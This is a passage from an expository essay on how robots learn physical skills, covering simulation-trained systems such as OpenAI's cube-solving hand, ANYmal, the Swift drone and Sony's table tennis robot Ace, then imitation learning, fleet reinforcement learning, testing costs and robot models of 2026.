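| Training | How the system tracked the faces | Completed half the sequence | Completed all of it |
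|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand | Sensors inside the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, several months | Sensors inside the cube | 60% | 20% |
| The same policy | Cameras only | 20% | 0% |

Each row covers ten trials, so 20% means two successes, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The sequence was unusually long, since almost every scrambled cube needs fewer than 26 turns. Long sequences are hard because small risks of failure add up. A hand that completes 97% of its moves gets through 22 moves about half the time and 43 moves about a quarter of the time.

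Later robot hands needed less special equipment. *DeXtreme* (2022) describes one that turned a block in an open laboratory, without the cage of cameras that surrounded OpenAI's hand. According to *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), simulation is still the usual way to train robots to turn objects in the hand, partly because people find it hard to demonstrate such movements.

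### Four-legged walking

Walking needed far less simulated practice. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues trained ANYmal, a robot the size of a medium dog, on a single personal computer. The simulator ran about a thousand times faster than real time and no training run took more than 11 hours, so ANYmal had at most about 15 months of simulated experience.

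Standard physics describes ANYmal's legs well, because they are stiff and turn on good bearings. Its motors are much harder to model, because they contain springs and respond to commands with a delay. So the team recorded commands and the resulting forces on the real robot, and trained a neural network to predict the forces from the commands. The simulator then used this network to model the motors.

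The policy worked on the real robot straight away. It beat ANYmal's previous speed record by 25%, and its average speed was 2.2% off the commanded speed, about one percentage point worse than in simulation. A separate policy learned to get the robot back on its feet after a fall, which Hwangbo and colleagues believe no four-legged robot of similar complexity had done before.

The next step was rough ground, where cameras often mislead a robot. Snow can leave the robot's map of the terrain empty, and tall grass looks like a solid obstacle. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) trained a "teacher" policy that received the exact shape of the simulated ground. They then trained a "student" to copy the teacher's actions using a map full of noise, offsets and gaps. The student learned to plan its steps from the map when the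 map was reliable and to feel its way otherwise.

ANYmal hiked a 2.2 km mountain loop in Switzerland in 78 minutes, compared with the 76 minutes a hiking planner suggests for people. It never fell, although it stopped for new batteries and to have a shoe reattached. The team needed only a policy that could cope with bad maps, not an accurate simulation of snow or grass.

Progress since then has been rapid. In *ANYmal Parkour* (Hoeller, Rudin and colleagues, 2023), the ANYmal robot learned to jump, climb and crouch to get past obstacles. Fortune reports that in April 2026 a humanoid robot ran a half-marathon in Beijing faster than the human world record.

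### Drone racing

A racing drone is even easier to simulate than a walking robot, because it touches nothing unless it crashes. Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich trained Swift in simulation to fly through a series of gates. Swift was rewarded for progressing towards the next gate and for keeping that gate in its camera's view, and penalised for crashing.

The first simulator was not accurate enough at racing speed. The team flew the real drone around the track for less than a minute and measured its path with external cameras. They compared this path with the simulator's prediction and with the drone's own estimate of its position. They then added both kinds of error to the simulator and continued training in it.

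In results published in 2023, Swift won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots and set the fastest lap. It reacted faster than a person can and had readings from onboard motion sensors that the pilots did not get. The pilots could often fly on after a collision, which Swift had not learned to do, and they would have coped better with a change in the lighting.

In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology, using a single camera, beat three former league champions in knockout races in Abu Dhabi. Aljalbout and colleagues say simulation played a key role in drones' victories over human champions.

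### Ace

Robots have played table tennis since 1983, when John Billingsley helped start a contest for them. According to Sony AI (2026), no robot had risen above amateur level in competitive play before Ace.

Ace learned its strokes entirely in simulation. The simulator has separate models for the ball's flight, its bounce off the table and its contact with the racket. Each combines equations with a neural network that corrects them. Practice shots start from recordings of people playing, as Sony AI's *Ace Research Project* explains.

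During training, the network that estimates future rewards receives perfect information from the simulator, while the policy receives only realistic sensor readings. The perfect information makes the estimates more accurate, and the robot doesn't need it in a match, where it uses only the policy. OpenAI had trained its robot hand in a similar way.

In April 2025, the table tennis robot Ace won three of its five matches against elite players, scoring 16 points directly from its serve to their eight. In its two losses to professionals, it won one game, according to Gizmodo. It returned more than 75% of balls spinning at up to about 72 turns per second, but spin in top-level play can exceed 160 turns per second.

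### How matches corrected the simulator

Stronger opponents hit shots that the simulator had got wrong. According to Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026), the team learned from hard smashes that its model overestimated air resistance on very fast balls, so simulated smashes dropped sooner than real ones. The team used match data to correct the models of flight, table and racket.

They also added shots from the matches to Ace's practice. These shots were faster and gave Ace less time to react, so the team added a reward for moving early to a good hitting position. A better simulator made Ace a stronger player, so its opponents hit faster shots, which supplied the data for the next correction.

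Serves needed real trials too. The team searched for good serves in simulation, but many failed when tested on the robot. Far fewer failed when the team varied the simulated toss of the ball, another use of domain randomisation.

Besides a better simulator, Ace got a larger neural network, stronger motors, a lighter base and faster ball detection, so nobody can say how much of its progress came from better simulated physics.

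Sony AI published the scores of its matches against professionals in 2026. Each match was the best of three games.

| Opponent | Best world ranking | Date | Matches Ace won | External umpires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagao (woman) | 195 | 17 February | 3 of 3 | No |
| Shiomi (woman) | 32 | 26 February and 18 March | 5 of 6 | No |
| Ono (man) | 296 | 4 March | 0 of 3 | No |
| Okano (man) | 179 | 18 March | 2 of 2 | No |
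| Kihara (woman) | 13 | 25 March | 3 of 3 | Yes |
| Ryuzaki (man) | 99 | 25 March | 1 of 3 | Yes |
| Igarashi (man) | 211 | 25 March | 1 of 2 | Yes |
| Hirano (woman) | 5 | 21 April | 2 of 2 | Yes |

Ace won 17 of the 24 matches. It won seven of the ten with external umpires, about the same share, so the lack of external umpires in the others probably didn't matter much. Ace beat seven professionals, but three of them, Nagao, Shiomi and Okano, lost to it only in matches that Sony ran as internal assessments. Nagao, Shiomi and Ryuzaki had no current world ranking. Some games ended 11–10, although international rules normally require a two-point lead.

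Ace won 13 of 14 matches against women but only four of ten against men. Miu Hirano, a two-time Olympic silver medallist, thought Ace could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men. The estimate for men looks too high, since Ace lost all three of its matches against a man whose best ranking was 296.

The players had not faced Ace before, and Hirano found it hard to read because it shows no emotion. Familiarity might help them, as it helped the people who learned to beat KataGo at Go, but Shiomi lost both her matches when she returned three weeks later.

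Ace also has physical advantages. It has nine cameras that track position and three sensors that measure spin, and it responds in about 20 milliseconds, compared with 230 for elite players. Billingsley told the Associated Press that Sony had used "sledgehammer techniques". Michael Spranger, the president of Sony AI, replied in effect that a machine built only to win could hit the ball too fast for anyone to return. Ace's speed and reach were meant to be comparable to a skilled player's. In the 2026 matches it hit about as fast as the professionals, but with less spin.

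### Friction, soft objects and homes

A table tennis ball touches the table or a racket for about a thousandth of a second and then flies freely, whereas a hand folding a shirt touches it continuously in many places as the shirt changes shape. Simulators handle such continuous contact badly. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that real materials deform under pressure and that friction changes as surfaces start to slide, but most simulators treat objects as rigid and use simplified formulas for friction. A simulated grasp may therefore hold when a real one would slip.

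OpenAI's hand ran into these limits with simple objects. Its median number of successes fell from 13 with a block to five with an eight-sided prism, and it managed only a few turns with a ball. Andrychowicz and colleagues suspected that the ball was harder because they had not varied the physics of rolling, or because a rolling object is more sensitive to small imperfections in the hand. The edge of an object also sometimes caught in a screw hole that the simulator did not include. The researchers did not use the hand's touch sensors because they could not simulate the readings realistically. People rely heavily on touch when they fold clothes or search a drawer.

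Swift had to fly only one track and Ace plays on a standard table, but a household robot would meet different drawers, fabrics and clutter in every kitchen. An engineer can randomise a drawer's friction in simulation, but has to think of including drawers that stick, drawers with child locks and drawers with a spoon jammed inside. People are even harder to simulate, and Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators usually give them simple, fixed patterns of movement.

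Success is also harder to define. Even turning one object to a target angle required more than one condition in *Visual Dexterity* (2022). When the only test was whether the object was close to the target, the policy tended to swing it back and forth around the right angle, so the researchers had to add penalties for finger and object movement. Defining a tidy kitchen would take many more conditions, and people would disagree about some of them.

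### Did the simulator or the score matter more?

Sports have clear scores, and the ones robots have mastered can also be simulated well, so the robots' success alone cannot show whether clear scoring or good simulation mattered more. Comparisons within a single project are more useful because the reward stays the same while the simulator changes.

OpenAI's test with the block is the clearest comparison because all five policies had the same reward and the same hand. Their median scores ranged from 0 to 13 depending on how the team had varied the simulator. With the cube, training failed completely when the ranges for the simulator's settings were set manually, but a long run with automatic ranges sometimes succeeded. In both cases, the results depended on the quality of the simulated experience.

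Anyone watching the real hand could count its successes equally well in all five cases. Wei could call a bad simulator a noisy check, but this again stretches "verifiability" to cover the simulator, here its model of friction.

The long wait for a good table tennis robot is weaker evidence, because cameras, motors and learning methods improved along with simulators.

None of these projects shows that a robot can learn without a clear reward, and a simulator often supplies one. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that simulated rewards may depend on facts that a real robot cannot observe, such as exact collisions. A simulator can measure how far a block is from its target at every step, while a real robot needs cameras and a trained network to estimate that distance. So a good simulator makes a task easier to check as well as easier to practise.

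The opposite case would be a skill that can be simulated well but has no agreed measure of success. If robots mastered many such skills, clear rewards would matter less than they seem to. Ace gives a small hint of why such skills are difficult. Its reward did not specify a style of play, and it learned to hit the ball earlier after the bounce than people do, even when waiting would be better. Its developers dislike the habit because it may limit the variety of its shots.

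### AI that writes rewards and builds simulations

AI models now help prepare simulators. Eureka, a system from 2023, uses a language model to write reward functions. Given a description of the task and the simulator's code, the model writes several candidate rewards as short programs. Eureka trains a robot in simulation with each one and gives the model the results, which it uses to write improved versions of the best reward.

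*Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* reports that Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts in 83% of 29 simulated environments, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. A simulated hand learned to spin a pen using one of Eureka's rewards. A successor, DrEureka, also chooses the ranges for domain randomisation, and it matched human-designed ranges for handling objects.

Eureka chooses the best reward using a separate measure of success, which people supplied. It can work out which intermediate steps to reward, as OpenAI's team did by hand for Dota 2, but it doesn't define success for a task such as tidying a kitchen.

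Other systems build the simulated scene. Aljalbout and colleagues describe methods that turn a single photograph of an object into a three-dimensional model, and others that infer from images or video how an object's parts move. A robot could use these methods to practise in a simulated copy of a particular kitchen. The copies still differ considerably from the real objects, and a photograph of a drawer does not show how hard a robot must pull to open it.

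## Robot manipulation since 2021: from trial and error to human demonstrations

OpenAI closed its robotics team in July 2021, less than two years after its robot hand turned the faces of a Rubik's Cube. VentureBeat reported that co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said it made sense to move to fields where training data was easier to get. The games researcher Julian Togelius thought that learning methods which need huge numbers of attempts belonged in simulation, because real robots are slow, expensive and prone to break. Many robotics teams kept working with real machines but largely replaced trial and error with training robots to copy people.

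### Behaviour cloning and its errors

While a person steers the robot through a teleoperated demonstration, a computer stores the camera images, the joint positions and the commands. Behaviour cloning then trains a network to predict the person's action from what the robot observed at that moment. In its simplest form, training reduces

L = average of ‖ π(o) − a ‖² over all recorded moments

where *o* is the observation, *a* is the person's action and π(o) is the action the policy would choose. The formula contains no reward, and the robot doesn't have to attempt the task during training.

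Demonstrations mostly show a task going well, which causes trouble when the robot makes a mistake. Suppose its gripper drifts a centimetre too far to the left. Few recordings show what to do from there, so the next prediction is more likely to be wrong, and the gripper drifts further. In the worst case, one mistake makes every later step wrong too. If the policy makes a first mistake with probability ε at each of T steps, the average number of wrong steps is then at most about

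ε · T² / 2

At 50 commands a second, a ten-second task has 500 steps. With one mistake per 1,000 steps, the formula gives a worst case of 125 wrong steps, whereas a policy that recovered immediately would make 0.5 wrong steps on average. Doubling the task's length quadruples the worst case.

One remedy is to predict a short sequence of actions, called a chunk, instead of a single action. In 2023 Tony Zhao and colleagues introduced ACT, a policy that works this way. With 100 actions per chunk, the ten-second task takes only five decisions, so the policy has fewer chances to stray. In one set of their tests, the average success rate rose from 1% with single actions to 44% with chunks of 100. The drawback is that, at this speed, a robot that finishes each chunk before looking again cannot react to changes for two seconds.

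Robots that learn by imitation also copy habits that nobody meant to teach. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, recorded 225 demonstrations of a small robot arm putting a green ball in a basket. The operator typically waited almost three seconds before moving. A type of policy called Diffusion Policy learned to stay still, and in 106 of 110 tests the arm never started. After Cowling cut the idle seconds from the recordings, the arm failed to start in only 15 of 150 tests. Two other policies trained on the uncut recordings always started, so the pause alone does not explain the failure.

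### From RT-1 to the π0 family

The table follows the main projects. Their success rates are not comparable, because each team chose its own tasks and tests.

| Project | Demonstrations | Robots | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1, Google, 2022 | About 130,000, over 17 months | 13 | Over 700 instructions | 97% success on familiar instructions, 76% on new ones |
| ALOHA with ACT, 2023 | About 50 for most tasks | One pair of arms | Six | 80–90% on tasks such as inserting a battery |
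| Open X-Embodiment, 2023 | Over a million, pooled from many laboratories | 22 types | Over 500 skills | On several robots, 50% more success on average than the laboratories' own methods |
| π0, Physical Intelligence, 2024 | About 10,000 hours | Seven types | 68 | Folded laundry after extra training; tests gave partial credit |
| π0.5, Physical Intelligence, 2025 | About 400 hours from mobile robots, plus other data | Several types | Household chores | Tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from its training data |

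RT-1's robots averaged about 19 demonstrations each per day, while the seven arms in Google's MT-Opt project averaged more than 200 practice attempts each. But a robot learns little from most early attempts at a hard task, whereas a good demonstration shows it the whole task. ALOHA made demonstrations cheaper, with equipment that cost less than $20,000. Its operator moves two small arms by hand, and two larger arms copy them.

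π0 and π0.5 are vision-language-action models. They start from a network that has already learned from images and text, and further training teaches it to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Such a model already knows what a sock looks like before it sees a demonstration.

None of this training required an automatic check of whether the robot had succeeded. Many of the tasks have outcomes that can be checked, but not easily at scale, and robots improved at them anyway. This counts against the broad version of the verifiability claim. AlphaStar had also started by copying people, but it could then practise against other programs and get a definite result after every game.

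Comparing a predicted action with a recorded one is a fast, objective check, as Wei could point out, but it measures resemblance to a person, which Deep Thought's programmers had found to be an unreliable guide to strength in chess. In robotics, Cowling fine-tuned π0.5 by changing less than 0.1% of its weights. The final training ran well past the point where prediction error had stopped falling in a pilot run, yet the arm succeeded in only 4 of 110 tests. When about 17% of the weights were trained on the same demonstrations, the arm succeeded in 130 of 200 tests, a difference that only running the arm revealed.

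### The dispute over robot data

Language models learned from text that people had already written. Potter's *How to Train Your Robot* (2026) cites an estimate of 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of good, accessible text, and notes that robotics has no such public stock. In a 2025 article in *Science Robotics*, the roboticist Ken Goldberg put the gap at 100,000 years, roughly the time a person would need to read the text used to train a large language model. At 240 words a minute without a break, a person would read about 12.6 trillion words in that time. Watching π0's 10,000 hours of demonstrations without a break would take about 14 months.

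The comparison gives a sense of scale, but it treats an hour of reading as equal to an hour of robot movement, and nobody knows how the two compare as training data. A robot may also not need to learn everything from robot data if a language model already supplies information such as what cups and drawers are for. Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots useful enough to sell, so that they collect data while they work.

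More teleoperation is the most direct way to close the gap. The recordings come from the robot's own body, so they match what it can do. But Potter points out that each recording takes a robot and a person's time, that the controls are clumsy, and that only a fraction of the recordings seem useful. Quantity may also not be the main problem, since research that Cowling cites found that the variety of rooms and objects mattered more than the number of demonstrations in each. If so, a laboratory would gain much more from recording in a hundred kitchens than from recording another thousand demonstrations at the same table.

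Video of people doing chores offers that variety at much lower cost. *GR00T N1* (2025) describes a humanoid robot model that learned from human video, synthetic data and robot recordings. However, a video doesn't contain the robot commands needed to reproduce the movement or show how hard a hand presses.

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued in a 2025 essay that this omission will prevent today's humanoid robots from learning dexterity by watching people, because human dexterity depends on touch. A hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and people with numbed fingertips take several times as long to light a match. Brooks adds that researchers have no established way to record touch, unlike sound and images. Teleoperation often leaves out touch too. Potter notes that operators frequently cannot feel what the robot is holding.

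Robots have since done several things that seem to require touch. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that in a November 2026 test on real robot arms, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier valid attempts. Cameras can therefore replace touch in more tasks than expected. But the article also reports that success rates drop markedly when a task involves complicated contact, tools or soft objects, as Brooks would predict. It is unclear whether better touch sensors or more practice would fix this.

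In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder argues by analogy with language models that robots should practise in simulation after learning by imitation. Language models first learned to predict text, which rewarded confident guesses even when they didn't know the answer. Developers then made them more reliable through reinforcement learning, which scores whole attempts by their outcome. Vedder thinks robots are still in the imitation stage, and that people cannot keep correcting them by hand for every new task. Vedder proposes copying real scenes into a conventional simulator, letting the robot practise there, and then returning it to the real world.

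The analogy is weaker for robots in one respect. A language model practises mathematics in the same medium in which people will use it, whereas a robot that practises folding in simulation learns on badly simulated cloth and then has to fold real cloth. Vedder could reply that the robot would start from real demonstrations and use simulation only to improve, which OpenAI's hand could not do. That seems plausible, but the simulated cloth still has to behave realistically enough that a robot that folds well in the simulator also folds well in a home.

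### Reinforcement learning after imitation

Other teams have returned to training real robots through practice. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) note in *π∗0.6* that a policy that only imitates can at best match its demonstrations. They started with a vision-language-action model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and let it practise folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. A person labelled each attempt a success or a failure, and an expert sometimes took over when the robot was going wrong.

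A single label at the end of several minutes' work is a very sparse reward, so the team trained a second network to estimate how many steps remained until success. The difference between two estimates shows whether a stretch of work went well:

advantage = steps left before − steps left after − steps taken

Suppose the network estimates that 300 steps remain, and 50 steps later it estimates 220. The advantage is 300 − 220 − 50 = 30, so the robot is 30 steps ahead of the first estimate. If a sleeve slipped and the later estimate rose to 400, the advantage would be −150. The policy trains on both stretches, each labeled by whether its advantage was above a threshold. When the robot is deployed, the policy always receives the label for good actions, so it can learn from failures without copying them.

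On the hardest laundry task and on espresso, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. These tasks involve cloth, cardboard and liquids, which simulators handle poorly. The experiment also partly supports Wei, because the policy needed to know which attempts had worked to improve beyond imitation. But a person checked the results by looking at the shirt, which is slow and hard to do in parallel. Many demonstrations had already made the policy good enough to learn from relatively few such checks.

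*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a larger experiment, with up to 96 robots sharing what they learned. The robots started from π0, and people trained them with demonstrations and corrections. After that, nobody showed them any more actions, and they improved in four steps:

1. The robots attempt the task, and an operator labels each attempt and resets the scene.
2. For each failure, software takes up to three seconds of images and joint positions from just before the end.
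3. It searches the fleet's successful attempts for the moments that look most similar, typically keeping the ten best matches.
4. The shared policy trains more heavily on what the successful robots did at those moments.

The robots still learn by imitation, but they imitate each other, and the success labels determine what they copy. The five tasks were arranging flowers, folding clothes, charging a phone, assembling a stool and packing a phone, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Tsinghua, Infinigence AI et AgiBot entraînent 96 robots réels à apprendre* (2026). The final policies succeeded in 93.3% to 99.2% of 120 trials per task on two robots that had supplied no training data. Success at packing a phone rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, while a fleet of 16 robots practising for the same length of time reached only 86.7%.

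Le Fil Robotique counts 9,834 attempts and 30 faults. A fault occurred every 22 minutes on average, which implies a run of about 11 hours. Other robots kept working during a fault, and faults used up only 1.3% of the total robot time. A single robot would have needed about six weeks to do as much. The robots made far fewer attempts than the 800,000 grasps in Levine's 2016 experiment, presumably because they could already do most of the task. People still had to label and reset every attempt. At 20 seconds per reset, 9,834 resets would take 55 hours, so the human work grows with the fleet even though nobody has to demonstrate anything.

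### What testing alone costs

Finding out which policy is better takes a lot of work. For the ball-and-basket study, Cowling trained four widely used policies on different numbers of demonstrations and ran 1,340 scored tests over 17 days. The table gives success rates for the versions that worked best. Most of these rates are based on 40 tests, but those for Diffusion Policy are based on 20 to 50.

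| Policy | 12 demonstrations | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT, trained from scratch | 3% | 28% | 45% | 93% | 88% |
| π0.5, fine-tuned | 40% | 70% | 68% | 75% | 73% |
| SmolVLA, fine-tuned | 5% | 10% | 53% | 35% | 38% |
| Diffusion Policy, idle seconds removed | 0% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 40% |

π0.5's earlier training on many robots gave it a large advantage when demonstrations were scarce. By 100 demonstrations, ACT seemed to have overtaken it, but the difference of 18 percentage points could be luck (p = 0.07). With 40 tests, a success rate is uncertain by about 15 points either way. When Cowling tested the same trained policy twice on the same ten arrangements of balls, the two scores differed by two successes out of ten on average.

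Each test lasted up to 30 seconds, and putting the balls back took another 20. Cutting the uncertainty from 15 points to 5 would require nine times as many tests, or 360 for each of the 20 combinations in the table. Those 7,200 tests would take up to 100 hours, and someone would have to reset the balls after each one. AlphaGo Zero's developers ran 400 test games for each new network without having to reset anything by hand.

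A test succeeded if the ball was in the basket within 30 seconds, an outcome as clear as any in a game. But video and joint recordings contradicted the operator's score sheet in 27 tests, and correcting it lowered total successes from 473 to 463. The work covered only one task, one arm and one table, and Cowling doesn't claim that the ranking would hold for any other task.

### Manipulation at the end of 2026

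The strongest new competitors to specialised robot policies are general-purpose models. In 2021 Ted Xiao, a scientist in Google's robotics division, suggested to VentureBeat that a general AI system that understood controllers and video might quickly learn to operate a robot. Five years later, Williams (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that an OpenAI robotics employee had given GPT-6 Astra a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes, and that after five tries it painted a good copy of a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Vedder attributes this ability to training that included first-person human video and teleoperation recordings. If that is right, much of this ability also comes from imitation.

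On the 16 real-world tasks that included the knot and the T-shirt, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The robotics company XDOF runs the test, repeating each task 30 times and having people label the results. The gain is far too large to be luck, and XDOF expects models to master the whole set before long, though the test uses arms at fixed workstations.

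Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models on simulated household and light industrial tasks. Each model had five practice attempts per task and was then tested on ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it had written. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 tests, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. It passed every test of playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and they put no laundry in the washing machine.

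This is strong evidence about the role of checking. The simulator scored all ten tasks, and a dish resting in a rack is as definite a result as a correctly played melody. The models practiced both tasks the same amount. The tasks differ in the movements they require, since pressing a key is much simpler than gripping a dish and lowering it between the prongs of a rack.

Specialised robot models have also improved. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts, while the earlier model always failed. It took down a hanging cup in 75% of attempts, up from 29%, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%, up from zero, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). These are large gains, but a robot that fails to sweep up about half the time is too unreliable for most households.

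The model also ran a humanoid robot on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed, with 96% success. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that the company did not disclose the number of trials or how long they lasted. If the 96% applies to each bracket, a robot that handled 500 in a shift would get 20 wrong. The task is also much narrower than housework. A factory can standardise its bins, and someone on the line can deal with mistakes.

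*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* ranks robots' work by how much responsibility people hand over, from a single action, to a complete task, to a series of coordinated tasks, to a standing role such as taking care of breakfast every day. Nearly all the results above concern the first two levels. Even the robot that folded laundry in a new home had only that chore, for about two hours. A standing role would require a robot to work for months, noticing what needs doing, coping with whatever it finds, and recovering from its own mistakes.

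Progress towards that has sped up sharply. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks. The share of their tasks on which the best policy succeeds at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% over a year, then to 43% in the next three months. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, and robots are still slow. Playground, which sells robot evaluations, projects that if the recent pace holds, the best system will finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year, for about $12 each. At that price, ten such tasks a day would cost a household about $44,000 a year.
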